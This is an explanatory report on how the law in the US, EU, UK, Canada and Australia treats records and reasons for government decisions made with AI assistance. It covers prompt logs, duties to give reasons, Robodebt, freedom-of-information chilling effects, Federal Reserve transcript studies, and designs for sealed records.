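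An official who types "What is the best argument against suspending?" is deliberating, as she would be if she asked a colleague. If a court treated every such question as part of the record, a cautious official might stop asking for counterarguments, which would make the advice worse. The exporter can contest the official's stated reasons without seeing the question.

Fox's prompt was different because it worked like a rule. He applied one test to more than a thousand grants, and the grantees couldn't contest the selection without knowing what the prompt was. In deciding that NIH had to add its termination forms, Young wrote that "guidance" is not "deliberation". He was writing about the forms, not AI, but a standing instruction to a model resembles guidance much more than a private exchange of views.

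The model's answers also have a weaker claim to secrecy than a colleague's advice. A junior official may soften her advice to protect her career if she expects it to appear in court, but this concern doesn't apply to a model. Its answers can still reveal what the user was thinking, especially in a long conversation. But once an official copies an answer into the decision, it becomes part of the agency's explanation and is no longer just a draft opinion.

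Taken together, these arguments suggest treating different parts of the log differently. The table shows how strong the case for inclusion seems to be.

| Material | Case for putting it in the record |
|---|---|
| A prompt or system prompt that applies the same test to many cases | Strong. It works like a rule |
| Source passages behind the briefing | Strong. They are evidence, and the official relied on them at least indirectly |
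| Output that the decider read or copied | Strong if she copied it. Otherwise the agency can argue that it was only advice |
| Output that staff cut before she saw it | Uncertain. She considered it indirectly, but it was also a draft |
| Exploratory questions and rejected drafts | Weak, unless there is evidence of bad faith or a contrived reason |

The exception in the last row matters because the evidence of bad faith may be in the material the agency wants to leave out. In the NEH case, the grantees could already see that 27 documents didn't explain how anyone had picked more than 1,400 grants. A more careful agency could produce a tidy record with a plausible rationale, and nobody outside the agency would have grounds to ask for more.

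Requiring the agency to list what it withholds would reduce this problem. From the entry "14 prompts to an AI assistant, 9 November, 15.20 to 15.50", the exporter would learn that someone had consulted the assistant at length just after Lindqvist decided, but not what the prompts contained. A judge could then read them in private. Arguments over such lists can take a long time, though. In February 2026, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon urged the plaintiffs to move past a "piddling" privilege dispute that was slowing their case.

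None of this is possible if the agency has already deleted the prompts, as the National Archives' guidance often allows. An agency that thinks its prompts are deliberative should therefore keep them in a separate, restricted file for as long as someone can challenge the decision. It can still argue that the prompts are not part of the record, and it can produce them if a judge disagrees.

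## What do European, British, Canadian and Australian law ask of AI-assisted reasons?

All four legal systems require an explanation that a person can understand and challenge, and even a complete log doesn't meet that standard. Lindqvist's rationale for suspending licence 7731 would probably meet it in most of them. The systems differ more in who can demand reasons and what the log is useful for.

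| System | Who is owed reasons | How detailed they must be | What the log can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | People affected by decisions of EU bodies, or of national officials applying EU law | Clear enough for the person to see why and for a court to check | Which data would have changed the result |
| UK | People to whom a statute or fairness gives the right | Can be brief, but must deal with the main disputed points | Whether a human was really involved |
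| Canada | People to whom a statute or fairness gives the right | Must answer the central evidence and arguments | Where an error in the reasons came from |
| Australia | Mostly people who can request them under a statute | Facts, evidence and the actual path of reasoning | Whether anyone decided at all |

### The European duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes being given reasons in a person's right to good administration. Article 41 binds only EU bodies, such as the Commission, but the Court of Justice applies a similar general principle to national officials who carry out EU law. An EU country's ministry that suspended a licence for thermal cameras would probably be applying EU export rules, so the principle would cover Lindqvist.

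In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court held that reasons must show clearly how the institution reasoned, but needn't cover every fact and point of law. Lindqvist's few sentences mostly meet that standard, because they name the condition she applied and the two facts that persuaded her. She did less well on the right to be heard, which Article 41 gives people before a decision that harms them. If she had shown the exporter the photograph first, the exporter might have told her the date.

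In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers, the Court also warned that people may be unable to find out why an AI program flagged a passenger, which could leave that passenger without an effective remedy.

### Explaining an automated score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, imposes a separate duty that covers decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She was puzzled because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

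The Court of Justice ruled on her case in February 2025. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. It might, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm wasn't enough, and CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, notes that neither was a detailed description of every stage of the process. A company could therefore break the law even if it handed over a complete and accurate log.

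A useful explanation for the woman whose housing claim received a fraud score of 81 might be: "Your score was high mainly because we had three addresses for you last year. With one address it would have been 40, and we wouldn't have stopped your payments." To write that honestly, the agency needs the original data and the same version of the model, so that it can change the addresses and run the claim again. Someone still has to write the explanation from the material in the log.

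If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically rule out access because a trade secret is at stake.

The exporter couldn't use this right, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. Lindqvist also made the decision herself, but having a person sign off on a decision doesn't always take it outside the rule. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

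### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a human makes with AI. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, she can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's introductory notes, published by Springlex, narrow the right slightly, since they refer to decisions based "mainly" on the AI output and apply the right only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

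An agency would need both parts of its decision record to answer such a request. The log shows the score the caseworker saw, and her rationale gives the main elements of the decision. The Act's logging rules don't require her to write a rationale, so the agency may have to ask her months later why she stopped the payments.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and the delay to the high-risk rules affects only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it already applies. But the rule that classes Annex III systems as high-risk is in the delayed sections, so an agency could argue that no such system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027 and that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover any of them yet.

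A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers chose which chapters to delay. The reasons the European Union gave for the delay, such as late technical standards, don't prevent an agency from explaining why it stopped someone's payments. This reply fits the purpose of the delay better than the agency's argument does, though it fits the definitions less well. No court appears to have settled the matter.

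The exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act, not just the logging rules, so a public agency with an older scoring system might be able to refuse Article 86 requests until August 2030. It would still have to follow the GDPR and its own country's rules on giving reasons.

### Britain: reasons where fairness requires them

British common law, the law that judges develop through cases, imposes no general duty to give reasons. In *Doody* (1993), prisoners serving life sentences wanted to know how the home secretary had set the minimum time they must serve. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that fairness entitled them to reasons, partly because they couldn't otherwise tell whether the decision was open to challenge. Many statutes also require reasons.

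In later cases, what deciders must explain depends partly on whether they followed advice. The Supreme Court held in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) that councillors owed the public an explanation for approving a large housing scheme in a protected landscape against their planning officers' recommendation. When councillors follow an officer's report, courts usually infer that they adopted its reasoning. A ministry might argue that an official who simply approves an AI briefing has likewise adopted its reasons.

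That would be a risky way to meet the duty. A planning officer is a professional and can answer questions about her report. If Lindqvist had written only "approved", her reasons would have been the page that Moreno shortened, including its unqualified claim that diversion to the army was likely.

The reasons can be short, but under the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), they should be intelligible and show how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed issues. They should also exist when the decision is made. Since *Ermakov* (1995), courts have let officials clarify their reasons later but seldom substitute new ones. A log entry proving that Lindqvist wrote her rationale at 15.05, five minutes before she decided, would therefore be valuable in a British court.

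The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of the GDPR rule on automated decisions. Organisations can now let software alone make significant decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An agency that says a caseworker was meaningfully involved will struggle to prove it if its log shows that she accepted each score after four seconds or pasted her reasons from the model's output.

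The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions describes six kinds of explanation, two of which match the parts of a decision record fairly well. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for the decision in plain language. A responsibility explanation identifies who developed and managed the system, and whom to contact for a human review. The names and times in the log help with the responsibility explanation, but only someone who knows the case can write the rationale explanation. The guidance isn't itself law, so an official who ignores it doesn't automatically lose in court.

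British judges have begun to disclose their use of AI. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax tribunal judge said that he had used an AI tool to summarise the documents for a procedural ruling, checked the summaries and made the decision himself. An official could make a similar disclosure in two sentences, but a reader would still need a log to verify it.

### Canada's visa refusals

Canada has the most cases on software-assisted reasons. They apply *Vavilov* (2019), where the Supreme Court said a reasonable decision is justified, transparent and intelligible. Judges start from the official's own reasons. The official needn't answer every argument but must deal with the central ones, and must explain more when the decision could seriously harm someone.

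Most of the cases concern Chinook, an Excel-based program that visa officers have used since 2018. According to the Federal Court in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), one part of the program sorts an applicant's details into columns and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the immigration department says Chinook contains no AI and doesn't recommend decisions. The cases are therefore only a guide to how judges might treat a language model.

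Applicants who objected to the software itself have generally lost. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the court said reasonableness decides the outcome "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", a passage quoted in Fasken's *federal court affirms the assistance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The applicant in *Raja* (2023) lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. Mondaq's *how to challenge a legal decision made with ai* describes a similar result in *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), where concerns about AI were speculative.

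Applicants who challenged the reasons did better. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were largely stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge accepted that stock phrases can be proper, but found the ones in this case illogical and set the refusal aside.

*Mehrara* comes closest to a ruling on logs. An Iranian woman trained in chemical engineering had run a production business until the pandemic stopped it. She applied to study management in Canada so that she could run one again. The officer saw no "logical progression" in this and refused her application. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because her study plan had explained the progression and the officer hadn't addressed her explanation.

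Her lawyers also complained that the department's daily deletion of the material Chinook generates left the court with an incomplete record. Battista disagreed, because he needed only her evidence and the officer's reasons to see the mistake. He held that working notes of the kind officers make in Chinook can't count as reasons, because they are reminders written before the decision and not meant to justify it. He wrote that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read every note of an official's passing thoughts. But he added that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where software has flagged an applicant as a risk.

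His approach works well when the person knows what evidence she submitted, because she can see what the reasons leave out. It works less well for the exporter, who has never seen the embassy note or the model's deleted warning. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants must show how a tool affected the decision but often can't get the information to do so. If the log is kept, a judge can check it when there is a specific reason for suspicion, without courts having to read it in every case.

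A Canadian government department's lawyers can't repair an official's poor reasons afterwards. In *Bista* (2026), the minister's counsel tried to supply reasoning that the visa officer hadn't given, and the judge sent the case back (Canadian Lawyer, *Federal Court remits case*). US courts have a similar rule.

### Invented duties and an invented ruling

The problem arose with generative AI in 2026, when Canada's immigration department refused an application from Dr Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The department's description of her job included wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to the Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The refusal letter carried a notice that the department had used generative AI and that an officer had verified everything it generated.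 According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), this was probably the department's first such acknowledgement in a refusal.

The department reopened the file when asked, so no court ruled on it. The refusal would have been very hard to defend under *Vavilov* because its account of Adé's work was plainly wrong. The notice didn't help, because it described a check without showing that anyone had done it. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note from the immigration department, says that the department's tools don't refuse applications and that its officers remain accountable, which may be true but doesn't explain why her application failed.

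Her lawyer said, "I would love to see what the officer saw." A log could show him whether the model had invented the duties or the system had retrieved someone else's file, and perhaps whether the officer had opened her application. It would help the department prevent another such letter, but the false description would still not be a good reason for the decision.

Errors of this kind can also occur without AI. Canada's refugee board stripped a man of his refugee status, relying partly on a quotation from a Federal Court ruling that doesn't exist. The quotation seemed to settle the central question, whether criminal harassment was a serious crime under refugee law. In *Horvath*, decided on 3 November 2026, Justice Grant found it "completely unclear" where the quotation had come from and sent the case back.

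Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports that nobody raised AI in the case, that the man's lawyer blames carelessness, and that the board tells its members not to use AI for decisions. A record of the quotation's source might have shown whether AI produced it, though an official log couldn't rule out that someone had used a chatbot on their phone. The decision would have failed either way, because the man was owed reasons based on real law.

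### Australia: did anyone decide?

Australian common law also imposes no general duty to give reasons, as the High Court held in *Osmond* (1986). But a federal law of 1977 lets people affected by many government decisions request a written statement, which must set out the important findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. In *Wingfoot* (2013), the High Court held that a state law required a medical panel to set out its actual path of reasoning in enough detail for a court to see any legal error.

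Officials often write these statements only when someone asks, and a plausible justification written afterwards isn't the reasoning the decider followed. Lindqvist's rationale would be better evidence because she wrote it at the time, although it may not name everything that influenced her. The log can't show how she reasoned, but it can show that her account is wrong if she cites a document that reached the ministry a week after she decided.

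Parties sometimes dispute whether a decision exists. A tax official typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, with one payment. He paid, and the tax office then told him he still owed interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like such an expression, but the official hadn't concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must change as machines do more of the work.

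A log can prove when a letter went out, but the rationale is better evidence that a person reached a conclusion first, as the majority's rule requires. An agency that regrets a generous AI-written letter could therefore point to its own blank rationale field and argue that nobody had decided anything. Kerr's view protects the recipient better, since she can't see the field. Some Australian statutes, including those on social security and migration, avoid the problem by treating certain computer decisions as an official's own.

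### Robodebt

Robodebt, a major failure of automated government in Australia, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government averaged people's annual income from tax records over the year and used the result to claim that it had overpaid their benefits.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in total, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden income while on benefits and receives a demand for repayment.

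A perfect log of this calculation would contain the right tax figure, the right division and the exact time, and anyone who replayed it would get the same debt. But it couldn't show her a legal basis for assuming income she never had, because the law didn't allow the department to do that. In 2019 the government conceded in a court case that it couldn't establish a debt by averaging alone. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

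The commission recommended a legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear route to review. It also wanted agencies to explain in plain language how their automated processes work and to make the underlying rules available to independent experts. The government accepted these proposals at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

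A narrower reform, passed in 2024, is due to start on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. A claimant who reads the policy will learn that a program helps to calculate debts, but she will still have to ask for a statement of reasons to find out why she owes one.

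## Do mandatory records make advice less candid or push it off the record?

Mandatory records probably push some sensitive discussion into private channels, especially among senior politicians, but there is little evidence that they make officials' advice worse. In the best-studied case, at the US central bank, members came to meetings better prepared but questioned one another less once they knew outsiders would read the transcripts. The evidence on AI logs is still mostly anecdotal.

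### What a chilling effect can mean

In the licence case, Osei, the legal adviser, wrote "One article is thin." If he had expected a newspaper to read his note, he might have softened it to "Further corroboration may be helpful", and Lindqvist might have missed the point. He might have given her the original advice in the corridor and left it out of the file. Or he might have sent it from his own phone, in a message set to delete after a day.

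People use "chilling effect" for softened advice, unwritten warnings and private messages, but these do different damage. Softened advice makes the decision worse. An unwritten warning mainly hurts whoever investigates later. A private message hurts the investigator too, and it can also exclude colleagues who would have corrected a mistake in it. Evidence of one effect is little evidence of the others. Deleted messages, for example, don't show that advice was softened, because a minister who deletes his messages was probably quite frank in them.

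An automatic log doesn't depend on anyone remembering to take minutes, but an official can avoid it by using a chatbot on her phone, or she can stop asking the model for counterarguments. A compulsory rationale is harder to avoid, but she can fill it with bland sentences.

### How the law protects frank advice

The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold material covered by the deliberative process privilege. The material must come before the decision and form part of the discussion that led to it, such as a recommendation or a draft. Agencies must usually release facts that they can separate from the advice. Since 2016, they can withhold material only if they foresee actual harm from its release, and they can't use the privilege for records 25 years old or more.

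The privilege would fairly clearly protect Osei's note. The model's raw output might qualify as a draft, unless Lindqvist had adopted it as her reasons. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that an agency can't use the privilege to withhold advice it has expressly adopted as the basis for its decision. In a lawsuit, a judge can also override the privilege if the other side's need for the material is strong enough.

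Britain's Freedom of Information Act has two main exemptions for advice. Section 35 covers information about the making of government policy. Section 36 covers information that a minister or other senior person reasonably believes would be likely to inhibit free and frank advice if released. Even if an exemption applies, officials must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is stronger than the public interest in releasing it. A decision on one company's licence might not count as policy-making, so the ministry would probably rely on section 36.

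In both countries, someone else decides later whether the advice stays secret. When Osei writes his note, he can't be sure what they will decide, so even a broad exemption leaves him some reason to be cautious.

### When the central bank's transcripts became public

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its members are the central bank's governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased by staff. In October 1993, most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. The central bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and members expected it to publish future ones too, five years after each meeting.

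The change was an unusually good natural experiment because it surprised the members and was unrelated to how well they debated. Staff had also recorded the meetings before 1993, but the members now had different expectations about who would read the transcripts.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared how often members disagreed with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, before and after the change. They found that publication made members more reluctant to dissent. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, published counts from the same data. The table covers voting members at 32 meetings in each period.

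| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the chairman in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| Of these, governors | 17 | 5 |
| Of these, regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Voted against the chairman's proposal | 35 | 13 |

Dissenting votes (last row) fell by 63 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for spoken dissent, even though the committee published its votes both before and after 1993. Something besides the transcripts may therefore have brought members closer together, such as the new governors President Clinton appointed. Swank and colleagues checked whether interest-rate decisions had become easier and found no sign of it. The bank changed rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

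Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied what members said as well as whether they dissented. They used software that sorts words into topics, and compared the four years before the change with the four years after. The meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches. In the debate on interest rates, members made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions (down from about 1.4 per member per meeting to 1.0), but spoke 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers.

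Some of this could have other causes, since the economy had also changed and the bank began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of their reputation still to earn.

The change affected newer members in two opposite ways. In their prepared reports on the state of the economy, they cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics. In the less scripted debate on interest rates, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and were less likely to use the language of dissent. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in 1990, they found almost no such differences.

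The result on dissent is weaker than the others. Hansen and colleagues inferred dissent from the topics that members discussed, and this measure hardly changed across the committee as a whole. When they applied their comparison of newer and longer-serving members to Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded data, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Newer members nevertheless became more influential. The topics they raised predicted what their colleagues, including Greenspan, would discuss later better than they had before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. But influencing which topics come up doesn't prove that decisions improved, since a member can lead a committee towards the wrong question.

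*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tried to measure the decisions themselves. The researchers built a mathematical model of how members vote when they also want to look competent and unbiased, and fitted it to meetings from 1970 to 2008. They estimate that publication reduced dissent on average but made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although it did harm in booms and helped only in recessions. It mainly made members hold back their own leanings towards high or low interest rates.

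These estimates depend on the model, which reduces each meeting to a choice between looser and tighter policy with one correct answer. But they show that advice can improve even as dissent falls, if some of the earlier dissent came from bias.

### Did the real debate move elsewhere?

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would lead members to settle matters in private, one to one, before the meeting. Swank and colleagues argue that this happened. In their theory, experts want to look competent, and competent people tend to agree, so a committee prefers to hide its disagreements. If cameras or transcripts expose the formal meeting, members hold an informal one first. The public learns nothing more than before if everyone attends the informal meeting, but if some members are left out, the group can decide with less information than it would have had if the formal meeting had stayed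 private.

Their evidence comes partly from the memoir of Laurence Meyer, a former governor. He says Greenspan visited governors before meetings and later used a board gathering the day before, which the regional presidents didn't attend. Meyer calls this gathering "a much truer give-and-take". The counts in the table fit his account, because spoken dissent fell by 71 per cent among governors, who share a headquarters, and by 29 per cent among regional presidents. But the numbers for governors are small, and Meyer joined only in 1996, so he couldn't compare these talks with what happened before 1993.

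Private meetings can't explain everything that changed. When Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to meet Greenspan privately, the results became stronger.

A ministry that publishes its decision records could therefore expect longer, more careful notes from people like Moreno, and fewer awkward questions. Still, public votes alone would hide much of the disagreement. In *The FOMC*, the article that introduced the hand-coded data, Ellen Meade put the official rate of dissent at 7.5 per cent. She found that members disagreed about short-term interest rates in discussion roughly 30 per cent of the time, which historians know only because the transcripts survived.

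### What freedom of information did to British government

British politicians have complained about freedom of information for years. Tony Blair, whose government passed the law, later called himself an "idiot" for doing so, as Savage (2025) recalls in *The net widens Disclosure increases scope of FoI requests*. A University College London team led by Robert Hazell asked in some 120 interviews whether the law had made officials' advice less thorough, ministers' discussions less frank, or records poorer. According to the *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015), ministers strongly believed in a chilling effect, officials had a more balanced view, and Hazell found no strong evidence that the law had directly caused one. Records had got worse in places, but tight budgets and the move from paper to email could explain that.

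The law firm Kingsley Napley (2012) reports that the UCL team concluded the quality of advice hadn't suffered, although written records might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice itself.

Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, is similarly reassuring about officials, who told researchers they would get into more trouble for not having a record than for having one. He adds that departments' use of the exemptions in sections 35 and 36 has not suddenly increased. That is weaker evidence, because the exemptions can't apply to advice that was never written down.

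These findings aren't independent. Worthy was a member of the UCL team, and the parliamentary committee that left the law's protections for policy advice unchanged in its 2012 review referred to the team's work more than 40 times, according to REF's *Evaluating Freedom of Information*. The interview evidence is also limited because officials have reason to deny that they break record-keeping rules, and ministers who dislike the law have reason to exaggerate its harm.

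Evidence about senior politicians is more direct, because inquiries have recovered some of their messages. Vaughan Gething, later the first minister of Wales, wrote during the pandemic that he was deleting a group's messages because "They can be captured in an FoI". Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual" just after someone in the chat mentioned freedom of information. In Northern Ireland, an inquiry into a costly renewable heating scheme found that people had avoided keeping records of meetings in order to frustrate freedom of information requests.

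Officials sometimes use private channels for reasons other than secrecy. In 2022 the information commissioner reported that ministers and staff at the health department had used private accounts and apps extensively because they were quick and convenient, and generally not to avoid the law. Officials may use private chatbots for the same reason, so a ministry whose approved assistant is slow will lose records even if nobody fears disclosure.

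Sweden has had a right of access to official documents since 1766, and its historians have long debated whether this has led to "empty archives", with officials keeping sensitive matters out of the files because anyone can ask to see them. Kjell Östberg and Fredrik Eriksson are among those who have raised this concern. It is reasonable but hard to test, because an archive with gaps looks much the same whether officials feared readers, were busy, or had little to record. The law is also too old for anyone to compare the files from before and after it.

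### The first released chats

Britain's best-known AI disclosure began in January 2025, when a requester asked for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused. *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (DSIT, 2025) explains that the account mixed personal and official chats, that the law covered only the official ones, and that separating them in the full data file would cost more than the £600 limit. DSIT suggested a narrower request and a month later released the chats, which were rather dull.

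DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply. He did not ask the model to choose between policies. These questions might embarrass a minister a little, but they are hardly the half-formed arguments that the exemptions are meant to protect.

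Savage reported that the release had still caused frustration among ministers because of its possible repercussions. When asked about its other ministers, DSIT replied that none had used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The Scottish Government told another requester that it had issued no new guidance to officials or ministers after the story. By 2026, Tech.eu was reporting that the AI minister avoided ChatGPT for ministerial business, which may have been due to fear of disclosure, security advice or preference.

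In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the ICO, the UK regulator, has since confirmed that the law covers both the prompts staff write for work and the tool's answers, provided the authority holds them. If the tool keeps past conversations, staff must search those conversations when a request covers them, and they should move official material into the authority's own records. Officials worried about disclosure therefore have a reason to choose a tool that doesn't save conversations.

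AI may also make disclosure more likely. Hazell's officials were calm partly because they knew that a request for any particular piece of advice was unlikely. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that AI tools are increasing the number and complexity of requests. Requesters can also use these tools to search thousands of released pages for one awkward sentence.

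American releases are much larger. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025), journalists asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Most were mundane, but some were frank. One employee in Bellingham had trouble persuading the city to fund climate action and asked what to do. Another person pasted in the campaign website of their boss's opponent and asked for arguments against voting for the opponent. Several conversations end with the question "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", probably because the employees had just heard about the records request.

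The logs came from nearly every department in Bellingham and Everett, but none came from an elected official. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude in her job. She said that the chats weren't saved because she hadn't been logged in, and that she considered the work "transitory", a kind of record that officials don't have to keep for long. She said she now makes sure to log in, so publicity seems to have led to more recording in this case.

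Other local bodies are still working out their duties. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), from CSDA, an association of California local agencies, lists questions that these releases raise, including whether agencies must keep prompts and whether they could find them if someone asked.

Courts can also order people to disclose their AI prompts. In May 2026, a US court ordered an expert witness to hand over AI prompts in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group's lawsuit. Federal rules already require expert witnesses, unlike officials, to disclose the facts and data they considered in forming their opinions. The order doesn't remove an agency's deliberative privilege. But officials who read about it may not notice the difference, and their beliefs about disclosure affect what they type.

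### Has anyone measured a change?

None of this evidence compares what officials typed before their chats became public with what they typed afterwards. The largest collection, *GovChat* (2026), contains 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions between 2023 and 2026. About 20 per cent involved policy analysis and about 16 per cent involved contracting. *GovChat* compares officials' prompts with public collections of ordinary people's chats. It also reports that 19 per cent of the legal citations the chatbots generated were wrong, and that some officials delegated value judgements to the chatbots.

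Officials ask chatbots substantive and sometimes candid questions. Many of them probably hadn't thought about public records requests, so the collection may show how they write when they don't feel observed. But it contains only the conversations that somebody kept and released, so we can't use it to measure how much officials leave out.

A researcher could adapt the method from the central bank study. For example, imagined figures might show that staff in a city whose chats reached the newspapers sent 50 prompts each per month before the story and 40 after, while the number in a similar city without such a story fell from 50 to 48. If the two cities would otherwise have changed alike, the estimated effect of publicity is (40 − 50) − (48 − 50), or a loss of 8 prompts per person per month. That assumption could easily be wrong. Everett was moving its staff from ChatGPT to Microsoft's Copilot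 at about the time of the story, which would change the count for reasons unrelated to candour.

The count also would not show whether staff had stopped asking the questions in the eight lost prompts or now asked them on their phones. An anonymous survey could help to distinguish the two. The researcher should also check whether the remaining prompts had changed, for example whether staff asked less often for arguments against their own proposals.

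### Keeping both candour and evidence

Delayed release has the best evidence of any design, but that evidence isn't encouraging. The central bank waits five years, which is short compared with a career, and its members still changed their behaviour. A delay of 25 years would probably reassure more people, but by then the exporter's lawsuit would be long over, Lindqvist might have retired, and there might be nobody who could run the model. Delay therefore suits historians better than it suits the people the decision harmed. Officials can also exploit the delay by destroying the file before its release date, unless an outside body holds a hash of it.

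Another option is to seal the records and let only an inspector open them. US law treats cockpit voice recordings in a similar way. Pilots know that investigators may listen to the recordings after a crash, but the law bars investigators from publishing them, although they can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. It also limits how far the parties to a lawsuit can obtain the recordings.

The ministry could also make it technically hard for any one person to break the seal. It would encrypt the records and split the key so that any two of three bodies could open them together, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a toy version, the key is 7 and the ministry draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The inspector gets the point (1, 10), the national archives gets (2, 13) and the ministry keeps (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis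 at 7. Many lines pass through a single point, so one holder can't find the key alone. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. The software that splits the key must then erase the original key and the line.

Officials can use sealed records to hide other material. Hazell noted that in countries where cabinet papers are wholly exempt from disclosure, officials sometimes attached other documents to them to exempt those too. An official could likewise run an ordinary report through a sealed chat to keep it from being disclosed. Courts may also override a promise of secrecy. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them confidential until the speakers died, but US courts later made the college hand over some of the interviews for a murder investigation. New York's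 experience with hiring audits suggests that an inspector with the right to open files may not look at them closely.

A private scratch space would let officials question a model freely and save only what they wanted to keep. Swedish law has a similar rule for paper, since drafts and working notes generally don't become official documents unless the authority files them. A scratch space would protect officials who ask awkward questions, but it would also let them repeat a question until they got the answer they wanted. Suppose the assistant recommends suspending a licence 30 per cent of the time. If an official who favours suspension asks five times, the chance of at least one such recommendation is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. She could save only that answer, and the file would show that the model agreed with her but not that it had also given other answers.

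The software could limit this by logging the time and number of private questions without their text. A reader would then see that the saved answer was the fifth of five. Lindqvist might have had a good reason to ask again, such as a missing document, but somebody could at least ask her why.

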